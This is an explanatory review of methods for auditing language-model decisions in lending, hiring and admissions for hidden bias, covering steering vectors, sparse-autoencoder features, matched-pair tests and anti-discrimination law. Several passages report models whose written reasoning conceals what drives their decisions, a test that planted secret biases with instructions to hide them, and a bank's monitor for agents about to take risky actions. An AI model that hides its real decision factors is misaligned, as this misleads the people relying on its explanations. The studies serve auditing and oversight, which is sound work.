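| Same vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Most effective other direction of equal length | 66.5% | 8.5% |

The usual steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and they did almost nothing when the researchers shrank them to the natural size. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the intended one, although a random direction had a much weaker effect. The two tasks were hand-picked and unrelated to lending, but they show that a large steering vector can produce the expected answer without reproducing what the model normally does.

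In the third row, copying the correct activation into a single layer also failed, but copying it into all the remaining layers worked. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that a model doesn't use information just because changing it at one point has no visible effect.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including ones based on average differences, move activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This can be harmless if later layers don't respond to the change. But it can switch on pathways that are inactive in normal use, and the output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. In Gemma, a strong push in the middle layers could produce refusals through a pathway that no real application triggers.

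### Were the comparisons the same size?

The mortgage study has two comparisons that might answer this objection. One is the placebo, in which the within-race difference vectors changed far fewer decisions than the racial one. But the researchers multiplied each vector by the same $\alpha$, and the within-race vectors were much shorter. They don't report rescaling them to the same length. The within-race vectors may have changed fewer decisions only because the intervention was weaker, and Shih's Qwen result shows that this can matter a great deal.

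The other comparison takes the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and adds them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 turned every approval into a refusal at a strength of 10, while layer 24's own vector needed a strength of about 40 to change nearly all of them. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the later layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision. But the vector from layer 46 is also much longer, at about 1,200, so a strength of 10 adds a vector about 12,000 long at a layer where the natural difference has only begun to grow. Again, they report no adjustment for length.

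The cross-layer test does support the narrower claim that the late vector has some component layer 24 responds to, since the vector changed decisions in the expected direction. Testing a random vector of the same length would show whether that component has anything to do with race.

The researchers also take the small effect of steering in the late layers as evidence of suppression. A simpler explanation could be that the answer is largely determined by then, and few layers remain in which to change it.

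Copying activations between the two halves of a pair would avoid the problem of size. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such experiments, calls this an interchange intervention and argues that an analysis without one will fail to show how a network reasons. For a mortgage application, the researcher would replace only the part of the activation that lies along $\mu$ with the value from the applicant's twin:

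$$\tilde{h} = h + \left(\hat{\mu}\cdot(h_{\text{twin}} - h)\right)\hat{\mu}, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

If the applicant's activation measures 7 along $\hat{\mu}$ and the twin's measures 9, the exchange moves it by 2, however long $\mu$ is. Nguyen and Tan used a version of this method on college applications. The method can still create combinations of values that no real application has, as Grant and colleagues point out, but the change is no larger than the difference between two real applications. A single layer may not be enough, so the researcher should make the exchange at several layers together. The researcher should also look at the margin as well as the decision.

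Editing activations can give strong evidence when a study has these controls. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state, then edited the stored state without altering the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model continued from the edited state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. A similar result for race would require the edit to affect decisions as actually changing the name does, but in Gemma changing the name has no measurable average effect.

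### No feature for race

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find the racial signal with SAEs. They used Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 3, at four layers spread through the model. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation differed between the two groups of names, after allowing for credit score and the other fields. None of the features with the largest differences had a racial meaning.

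They offer two explanations. The dictionaries, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small, or race may be spread over many features, each of which carries only a little of it. The second possibility is a serious problem for any audit that starts from a feature inventory. Suppose 400 independent features each differ between two groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one of them separates the groups with an AUC of only 0.53, so an auditor reading the list would see nothing of interest. But the sum of all 400 differs by

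$$\frac{400 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{400}} = 2$$

standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.92. The attribute is easy to read from the model and absent from the inventory.

The first explanation is easier to check, because *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists larger dictionaries for the same model, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with about 262,000 features. If one of those had a feature for Black-associated names, the failure would be due to dictionary size. If none did, race could still be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, since a difference of 1 percent is smaller than the usual reconstruction error.

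The token position the researchers examined may also matter. A feature for a kind of name would probably fire on the name itself, near the start of the prompt, but in the rest of the study the researchers read features at the last token. The racial signal was also implicit, since no application stated the applicant's race. Ahsan and Wallace did find a race feature in clinical notes, but some of those notes stated the patient's race.

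The SAE result may seem to conflict with research showing that simple linear methods can usually detect sensitive attributes. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) compared linear classifiers with small neural networks on eight datasets and eleven families of models, covering groups defined by attributes such as gender and ethnicity. The linear classifiers were better on average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the small networks did better on tweets labelled for African American English and on one large collection of online comments. For the dialect, several models yielded no usable classifier, and OpenAI's embedding models, which generally did best elsewhere, were no better than chance.

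The two findings are compatible. A linear classifier can draw on every number in the activation, so the single direction it finds may combine hundreds of SAE features. Race can therefore be represented along one direction without having a feature of its own, as $\mu$ and the SAE search suggest for Gemma. But finding such a direction requires examples from both groups. If an attribute is unlisted and spread over many features, an auditor would have no feature label to notice and no reason to collect those examples.

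Tripathy and Buckmann recommend adding steering tests to audits of outputs, and suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to show that demographic difference vectors don't change decisions. Such a requirement would need to set the steering strength relative to natural differences and include control directions of equal length. If the strength were not specified, a vendor could fail because the steering was stronger than any applicant could cause, or pass by choosing weak steering.

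### Do lenders look inside their models?

There is little public evidence that lenders check activations for discrimination. The best-documented work comes from Barclays, where two quantitative analysts, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, used SAE features to flag biased language in loan texts (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2025). They wrote a few prejudiced sentences about gender, marital status and ethnicity, noted which features fired strongly, and measured what share of the active features in a new text were among those features.

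In the five published examples, the share was 36 to 41 percent for the flagged texts and 25 to 28 percent for the others. One of the unflagged texts mentions only a stable job and a good credit score, so many of the "bias" features evidently fire on ordinary loan language too. The method checks whether a text contains prejudiced wording, not whether a model refuses single mothers more often than other applicants with the same finances.

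Tatsat and Shater have since moved to other risks. In a second paper titled *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), they read activations to predict whether an AI agent is about to use an external tool and how risky the action would be. Probes on the raw activations predicted this better than probes on SAE features, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because a reviewer can inspect them. In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (October 2026), Mannix described the bank's monitor as a research setup.

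## Hiring, loans and admissions: black-box audits that found unlisted attributes

An outside audit can test for attributes that the researchers didn't choose in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a paper by Iván Arcuschin, David Chanin and colleagues from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, does this without access to any activations. It uses a language model to read some of the applications and list the attributes to test. Tripathy and Buckmann, by contrast, had to choose race before they could test mortgage decisions for it. Much of the case for reading activations depends on the idea that every outside audit has this limit.

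### From thirty applications to thousands of pairs

The researchers studied decisions about whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. They had 1,336 résumés with job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic student applications. For each task, they sorted the texts into ten clusters, took three from each and asked OpenAI's o3 model what in these 30 texts might sway a biased evaluator. They did not show it any decisions. It proposed between 131 and 260 attributes per task.

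For each proposed attribute, a second model made matched pairs of applications by adding the attribute to one copy and removing it from the other. A third model checked a sample of the pairs for other differences. The researchers dropped any attribute for which fewer than 75 percent of the sampled pairs were free of them. After the researchers also removed duplicates, 90 attributes remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

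McNemar's test then compares the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions. If the system accepts only the copy with the attribute in $b$ pairs, and only the copy without it in $c$ pairs, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

An attribute with no effect should give similar values of $b$ and $c$. When the researchers added Spanish to 1,175 résumés, the acceptance rate of the model QwQ-32B rose by 4.0 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.0000006. These figures imply that it accepted roughly 68 candidates only when their résumés listed Spanish and 21 only when they didn't, so $\chi^2$ is about $47^2/89 = 24.8$. The Bonferroni threshold for this model was about 0.0006, because the researchers tested 79 attributes.

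To save money, the researchers started with about 200 applications per attribute and doubled the number at each stage, stopping early if the result was clear or had almost no chance of becoming significant. Repeated checks normally produce more false positives, so they used much stricter thresholds in the early stages.

The researchers were looking for unstated influences on the models' decisions. Each model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, and the researchers removed any attribute that it cited as a reason in more than 30 percent of the relevant answers.

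### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. They found 52 significant effects. Of these, 45 concerned gender, race or ethnicity, and often came from several versions of the same test. The other seven concerned attributes that audits test less often.

| Attribute | Decision | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
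|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | +4.0 (QwQ-32B) |
| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Loans | +3.5 (Gemma 3 12B), +4.8 (Gemma 3 27B), +2.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Formal instead of casual tone | Loans | +3.3 (Gemma 3 12B), +4.4 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Minority instead of majority religion | Loans | +3.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this.

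The large share of familiar attributes is partly due to the instructions. The researchers told o3 to pay special attention to factors that should not affect the decision, and gave protected attributes as an example. An auditor looking for unlisted attributes could instruct it differently.

In a loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the older model GPT-3.5-turbo approved applicants described as Muslim 5.7 points more often than those described as Jewish, and 4.2 points more often than those described as Buddhist. Simbeck and Mahran found that Islam shared more SAE features with violence than other religions did. An auditor who took this association as a sign that GPT-3.5-turbo would refuse Muslim applicants more often would have been wrong. The two results don't contradict each other, because Simbeck and Mahran studied other models.

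A third of the 52 effects have 95 percent intervals that include zero, even though they passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the researchers used the Agresti–Caffo formula, which treats the two copies of an application as separate samples rather than a pair and so gives wider intervals. For the Spanish result, this formula gives a range of 0.3 to 7.7 points, while a calculation from the discordant pairs gives about 2.4 to 5.6.

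### Spanish, or any extra skill?

A model that prefers Spanish speakers might be favoring people who speak another language, or it might be favoring an ethnic group. To separate the two, the researchers added fluent French, German, Mandarin or Spanish to 200 résumés and tested four models. On average, Spanish raised acceptance by 4.4 points, Mandarin by 2.4 and French by 1.0, while German made almost no difference. They think this suggests an ethnic or cultural component. But none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model with a significant Spanish effect in the main study.

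Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. To see how much the wording of the pairs affected the results, the researchers generated new pairs three times and ran all the résumés through Gemma 3 12B.

| Added to the résumé | Change in acceptance in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Spanish ability | +2.6, +1.4, +0.7 |
| Basic Microsoft Office skills | +1.2, +1.9, +2.2 |
| Willingness to relocate | +3.1, +3.0, +2.2 |

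In this model, knowing Spanish helped about as much as knowing Microsoft Office. Some of the Spanish edits also added work experience, such as translating technical documents. The model may simply reward an extra line of qualifications.

The first 200 résumés had given a Spanish effect of 5.0 points for the same model. The settings differed, but small samples often produce exaggerated effects when a researcher looks only at the significant ones. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline results. But the effects that pass are more likely to be too high than too low, since a strict threshold favours estimates that came out high by chance.

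The English result is also hard to interpret. The models approved fewer loan applications when the researchers added grammatical errors. Such errors could come from someone who learned English late, but also from someone with dyslexia or little schooling. A black-box test can show that an edit changes the decision without showing which attribute the edit represents, much as an SAE feature can have a misleading label.

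### The largest effects were ones the models admitted

The filter for openly stated reasons removed some very large effects. Changing a candidate's address from a distant country to the city where the job was raised acceptance by 20.0 points, but the model's reasoning always mentioned location, so this effect did not count among the 52. English proficiency made a difference of 21.5 points in hiring, but was cited in 79 percent of the models' answers.

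The filter makes sense for studying whether a model's explanations are honest. A fairness auditor should switch it off, because an applicant denied an interview over imperfect English is no better off when the model's explanation includes that reason. Some of these effects may be legitimate, as when a job requires the candidate to live nearby, but that is a separate question from whether the explanation includes them.

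The filter can also make a model look fairer than it is. Grok had no reported effects in university admissions, but the filter had removed 69 of the 79 attributes before testing because Grok openly discussed them. For instance, Grok inferred applicants' ethnicity from their names and sometimes counted it in their favour.

### What the search misses

To measure how many biases the method detects, the researchers planted some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to approve or reject loans according to a given attribute and to keep this secret in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases, or 85 percent, and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. It missed the other six because the filter wrongly classified the attribute as mentioned by the model.

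However, all 20 attributes in this test came from the method's own list of proposals, so the 85 percent measures how well the method confirms an attribute once a language model has proposed it, but not how often the language model would propose the right one. The instructions to always approve or always reject also made these biases much stronger than those a model would normally learn.

The researchers acknowledge that an attribute is never tested if the proposer doesn't propose it. What it proposes depends partly on the text it is given. If one letter in 100 mentions an illness, a random sample of 30 letters has a 26 percent chance of including such a letter, while a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. None of the 52 effects concerns health or family status, and many résumés and loan applications mention neither.

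This part of the problem is cheap to reduce. Across all three tasks, the 90 requests to o3 cost $1.19 out of a total of $5,043, so reading 3,000 applications would cost about $40 at the same price per request. A language model can also draw on broader knowledge of possible grounds than a single expert, and might propose caste, for example, after processing a few Indian surnames. But reading more text won't help with a cue that neither people nor language models recognise as meaningful.

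Some attributes were suggested but never tested. The proposer suggested age in hiring, but the edits that made a candidate look older also added decades of experience, so the quality check rejected it. An auditor could avoid this problem by writing different dates of birth into otherwise identical résumés. The same check removed school prestige because the edits also changed the type of degree. In hiring, it removed 167 of 257 attributes.

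The method can also miss small effects, because with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the corrected threshold it reliably detects only effects of at least about 4 to 5 points. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender effect every time and effects of English proficiency and tone four times, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. An auditor should run the search more than once before concluding that an attribute has no effect.

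### When a simple test hides race and gender

Even a listed attribute can escape a black-box audit if the test is too simple. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used the same collection of résumés and gave candidates names that suggested they were Black or white and male or female. Every prompt also told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of at most about 2 points, which agreed with earlier studies.

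The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page and the job's location. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10 percent. The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

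One likely reason is that the simple test was too easy to pass. The four open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates on it, which left few close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter. With the realistic details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent. An auditor could check for this by making the job more selective until about half of the candidates pass.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, but Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender as a factor in its reasoning for any of them.

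Pooling results can hide a gap in the same way. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a commercial hiring platform. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they combined hiring outcomes across jobs. If the tool had selected Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group for each position, about 29,000 more of their applications would have advanced. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Black applicants sent over a quarter of their applications to positions where the tool's results would trigger federal scrutiny. An auditor who finds an unlisted attribute should also test it job by job, because a penalty in one job can offset an advantage in another when results are pooled.

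### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used outside tests to find the gaps but activations to reduce them. For each layer they computed the difference between a model's average activations on texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and scaled it into a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed every activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is halfway between the two groups' averages along $u$. If these averages are 9 and 7, every candidate's activation gets the value 8 in that direction. Ordinary ablation would set it to 0, which may be far from anything the later layers normally receive. In early trials, ablation left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

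The new method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from separate synthetic texts but also worked on real résumés. Ahsan and Wallace had much less success with race features in clinical notes. The tasks and models differ, but one reason may be that Karvonen and Marks edited a whole direction at every layer instead of a handful of labelled features.

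They also tested a hidden cue by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, and editing the models with the race direction computed from the synthetic texts greatly reduced this effect too. This suggests that the models treated the college as a sign of race and weren't judging only its quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's career experiment lacked this kind of test. Repeating the edit with random directions would make the evidence stronger.

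The side effects varied by model. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two models but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. That model's acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But if the two groups are equally large, raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's raises the overall rate by only half the gap. Even a 12-point gap would explain only 6 of the 13.5 points, so the edit must have changed something else about how the model judges candidates.

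### The Dutch students who lived near their parents

All these tests start with a named attribute, whether a person or a language model proposes it. An auditor can also search for badly treated groups without naming them first. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes such a search by researchers working with the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO). From 2012 to 2023, the agency used an algorithm to decide which students to investigate for misuse of a grant for living away from home. Privacy law often prevents organisations from collecting data on ethnicity, so the researchers wanted a method that doesn't need it.

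The auditors used a clustering tool that groups people by their recorded characteristics and looks for the groups that the algorithm treats worst. The audit covered more than 250,000 students. In the cluster with the highest bias score, students were more often in vocational education, lived close to their parents, and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50.

These characteristics closely match the algorithm's inputs. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the algorithm used level of study, age and distance from the parental home. It labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent, who tend to live further from their parents. The clustering tool could find the combination of inputs, but the researchers needed aggregate statistics on migration background to learn who was in the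 affected group.

The disparity was also already known, because journalists had reported that the agency disproportionately targeted students with a migration background, as Cursor's *State Commission* recounts. The audit therefore shows that clustering can recover a real disparity without ethnicity data, but not that it would have revealed the disparity before journalists did. Still, the consequences were large enough to make an early warning valuable. *DUO CUB*, the project page of the organisation Algorithm Audit, lists €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

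This case also shows that an audit of internals alone can miss a disparity. The algorithm had an input for distance but none for migration background. It could produce a disparity without representing migration background at all, because migration background was connected to where the students lived. An auditor could have read every rule in the algorithm and found no sign of ethnicity.

Some cluster will always have the worst results, even if the algorithm treats everyone equally, so the auditor should measure the gap again on a fresh group of people. Clustering also works only with recorded characteristics. If no column records a long illness, the ill applicants may end up spread across all the clusters.

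### Accents that no transcript contains

A language model that reads interview transcripts is unlikely to propose accent as an attribute, because transcripts don't record it. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study that tested speech directly. OpenAI's and Google's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores in interviews and tests than American and British speakers, even though everyone read the same script. Differences in voice or recording quality, rather than accent, could explain the gap, unless they average out over the speakers in each group.

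Other audits suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *VIBE* (2026), a test of audio models with recorded human speech, accent affected advice most and reviews of job candidates least. With a second set of 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews. Models ranked similarly for both sets of speakers (correlation 0.76), so some seem consistently more sensitive to accent than others.

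The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the answers that three speech models gave to people with different accents. When a language model judged two answers at a time, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6 percent of comparisons and lost to every other accent. When the judge picked the best and worst answers from larger groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. On respectfulness, 88 percent of the paired comparisons were ties, so an audit for rudeness alone would have found almost nothing.

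Accent can also affect applicants at the transcription stage, before the scoring model receives any input. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) quotes the researcher Koenecke, who says many of the largest US companies use HireVue, a tool that transcribes and scores recorded interviews. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments consider only job-related skills. If a system makes more transcription errors for some accents and then scores the transcript, the scoring model may penalise garbled answers without representing accent. An auditor would need to test the whole system with recordings, because the scoring model's activations might not reveal the cause.

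Dialect can also appear in writing. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. Auditors could test whether these associations affect decisions by submitting matched applications in two dialects. If the sample included people who write in dialect, a language model that reads the applications could plausibly propose dialect as an attribute, which it could not do for accent.

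### Could features supply the list for a black-box test?

Internal and black-box searches have different weaknesses:

| | Internal search | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations of the system, or of a separate model that reads its inputs; decisions to connect features to outcomes | The ability to submit many altered inputs and see the decisions; clustering needs only past records |
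| Source of hypotheses | Features, with labels usually written by a language model | A person or language model that reads the inputs; clusters of recorded characteristics |
| What a positive result shows | A feature fires on some inputs and may predict decisions; showing use takes ablation or matched pairs | For matched pairs, the edit changes the decision; for clusters, one group fares worse |
| Typical false alarms | Wrong labels, chance correlations, features that only register a word | Edits that change more than the intended attribute; the worst of many clusters |
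| Typical misses | Rare attributes, absorbed features, attributes spread over many features | Attributes nobody proposes or can edit cleanly, small effects, unrealistic prompts |
| Cost | $1.29 for Movva and colleagues' hypotheses on one dataset, before any matched pairs | About $97 per significant effect in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues |

The internal cost covers only finding and labelling candidates, while the black-box cost also includes testing them. Generating pairs and collecting decisions on them made up about 94 percent of the black-box study's total cost, and an auditor who starts with features has to pay for these steps too.

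No published audit of decisions about people appears to have used matched pairs to test attributes drawn from a feature inventory. Movva and colleagues tested feature-based hypotheses, but on outcomes such as headline clicks. Karvonen and Marks came closer in an exploratory analysis. They ranked SAE features by their estimated effect on a model's yes-or-no answer in the simple hiring test, where the model seemed unbiased. Models with more race and gender features near the top of this ranking tended to have larger gaps in the realistic test.

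That would be useful as an early warning, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that the pattern they found could be due to chance. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent. Because they searched for race and gender features, the analysis doesn't show that features can reveal an attribute nobody had in mind.

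It would be fairly easy to compare attributes proposed from SAE features with those proposed by a language model that has read the same applications. The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* accepts attributes from any source, and the researchers already used this option to test French, German and Mandarin. An auditor could take 50 proposals from each source, hide where each came from, and test them all with matched pairs. The researchers' estimates put the cost of testing 100 attributes on 1,000 applications at about $90 to $550 for one model. The auditor would then count the confirmed attributes that appear only on the SAE list. Adding a third list, from an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the reading model, would show whether finding those attributes required anything the model had learned or only the words in the applications.

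## Which attributes the law protects, and which it leaves out

An auditor who has confirmed an unlisted attribute with matched pairs still has to find out whether the law forbids its use, which depends on the country and the kind of decision. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans for applicants from minority religions than for those from the majority religion. American and British law both forbid lenders to use religion, whichever religion benefits. The EU's equality directives cover religion only in employment, so they don't cover this lending result, although some member states have stricter laws.

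### Health, family status, religion and region

Discrimination laws usually list the attributes they protect, which lawyers call grounds. In the United States, the list depends on the sector. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, where the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) adds disability and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) adds genetic information. The Fair Housing Act covers rentals, sales and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit.

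*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) summarises the EU's four main equality directives. One covers racial and ethnic origin in many settings, two cover sex, and one covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more grounds, but the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law.

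| Law and sector | Health | Family status | Religion | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, employment | Disability, genetic information | Pregnancy | Yes | National origin |
| US, housing and mortgages | Disability | Pregnancy, children under 18 | Yes | National origin |
| US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not listed | Marital status | Yes | National origin |
| EU directives, employment | Disability | Pregnancy, maternity | Yes | Ethnic origin |
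| EU directives, goods and services | Not listed | Pregnancy, maternity | Not listed | Ethnic origin |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Disability, genetic features | Not listed, but the list is open | Yes | Not listed, but the list is open |
| UK, Equality Act | Disability | Pregnancy, maternity; marriage and civil partnership at work only | Yes | National or ethnic origin |
| France | State of health, disability | Family situation, pregnancy | Yes | Place of residence |
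| India, Constitution | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Place of birth |

The French list applies to hiring and to goods and services, though insurers may consider health for some risks. India's list also includes caste and, for public jobs, residence, but it applies mainly to the state.

Health is a wider category than disability. The ADA defines a disability as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as walking or concentrating. Since 2008 it has also covered people an employer rejects because of a real or supposed impairment, unless the impairment is minor and likely to last six months or less. The UK Equality Act generally requires a substantial effect that lasts at least 12 months, though it covers cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis from diagnosis. A hiring model that penalises a four-month absence after an operation might therefore fall outside the British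 rules on disability but within the French rules on health.

GINA stops American employers and health insurers from using an applicant's family medical history, such as a mother's breast cancer. It doesn't cover an illness the applicant already has, and it doesn't apply to life insurers. A single feature labelled "illness" could respond to a short illness, a lasting impairment and a family history, so an auditor should write separate pairs for each.

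Protection for family status varies the most by sector. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids a mortgage lender's model to mark down applicants for mentioning young children. For a car loan, the lender has to follow only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lists marital status but not parenthood, though its regulations forbid lenders to assume that people will earn less because they are raising children. In Britain, an employer who penalises mothers and fathers equally may not be discriminating directly on any listed ground.

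Region also covers more than national origin. The mortgage applications in the Bank of England study listed a US county, and no federal law makes a person's county a protected attribute. In 1980 an American court accepted that Title VII covers Cajuns, but because they descend from French-speaking Acadians, not because they live in Louisiana. British law treats Scottish and English as national origins, but it does not protect someone from the north of England against an employer who prefers southerners. French law has protected place of residence since 2014, so it would cover a penalty on applicants from a particular suburb.

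### Closed lists, open lists and obesity

The grounds in the EU directives form a closed list, which courts can interpret but not extend. An open list gives examples and leaves room for more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, ends its list with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted HIV infection and place of residence as such a status, although the pensioners who claimed discrimination based on residence lost their case. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also describe fully open provisions, which name no grounds. For example, Article 20 of the EU Charter declares everyone equal before the law. In theory, someone could use such a provision to challenge unequal treatment based on their type of car.

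The closed list does not include obesity. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, alleged that the municipality of Billund had dismissed him because of his weight. In *Case C-354/13* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no general principle of EU law against obesity discrimination at work. The commentary *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund* explains that the court followed its earlier ruling in *Chacón Navas*, which concerned a worker dismissed while on sick leave, and refused to extend the list by analogy.

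Obesity can still count as a disability. Under the official headnote, reprinted in *Case C-354/13, Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)*, there must be a limitation from long-term impairments that may keep the person from working on equal terms with others. The Court only set out this test and left the Danish court to apply it, although Wachter (2022) writes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that the Court denied Kaltoft this protection. Even a successful claim would help only at work because, as O Cathaoir (2014) noted, EU law doesn't ban disability discrimination elsewhere.

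So comparing a matched pair of applicants who differ only in body weight can't show whether a hiring model breaks EU law. If the model rejects heavier applicants, one whose weight limits their mobility may have a claim, while another of the same weight may not.

The Court has been equally strict about combinations of grounds. In Parris, a pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Gay men of the claimant's age in Ireland could not legally have done so. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation on its own, and refused to recognise a new category that combined them. But a listed ground can sometimes protect people who don't have the attribute themselves. In Coleman, the Court accepted that an employer can discriminate on grounds of disability against a mother whose child is disabled. A model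 that penalises mentions of caring for a disabled child could therefore fall under the directive, even though family status isn't on its list.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that open lists give more room to judges' biases and make outcomes harder to predict. A court may also accept a new ground but protect it weakly. For example, the European Court of Human Rights treats immigration status as partly a matter of choice, and so accepts weaker justifications for treating people differently because of it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that choice is a good criterion, since most laws protect religion, which people can change, and universities may select students for talents they didn't choose. They also report continuing debate over whether low income, little education, obesity and unhealthy habits belong on the lists.

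### Writing style, postcodes and other proxies

None of the laws in the table lists formality of writing as a protected attribute. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, two Gemma models approved formal applications about 4 percentage points more often than casual ones. A rejected applicant would have to connect casual writing to a listed ground through the rules on indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes indirect discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages people of a certain racial origin or another protected group. The company may still be able to justify the practice.

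The disadvantage to the protected group can be much smaller than the model's penalty. Suppose a share $p_A$ of group A and a share $p_B$ of group B write casually, the groups are otherwise alike, and casual writing lowers the approval rate by $d$. The gap between the groups is then

$$\text{gap} = (p_A - p_B)\, d$$

If 30 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another write casually, a penalty of 4 percentage points for casual writing produces a gap of 0.4 points between the groups' approval rates. With approval rates near 50 percent, an audit that compared the two groups would need about 245,000 applicants from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. Testing matched pairs of applications that differ only in writing style would reveal the penalty with far fewer applications. To learn which groups the penalty affects, the auditor would also need to know how often each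 group writes casually.

The existing lists come closer to covering Spanish ability. Article 21 of the Charter includes language, and the French list includes the ability to speak a language other than French. In the United States, a claimant would usually have to claim discrimination based on national origin. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* says American law has not settled when language, caste, religion, birthplace or residency stands in for race.

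European rulings also differ on whether place can stand in for ethnicity. In a Bulgarian town, an electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but under two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this could be ethnic discrimination, even against a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma. Two years later, in Jyske Finans, the Court considered a Danish lender that had asked a customer for extra identification because he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. It refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* cites this refusal as a reason it is still uncertain how closely a proxy must be connected to a protected ground.

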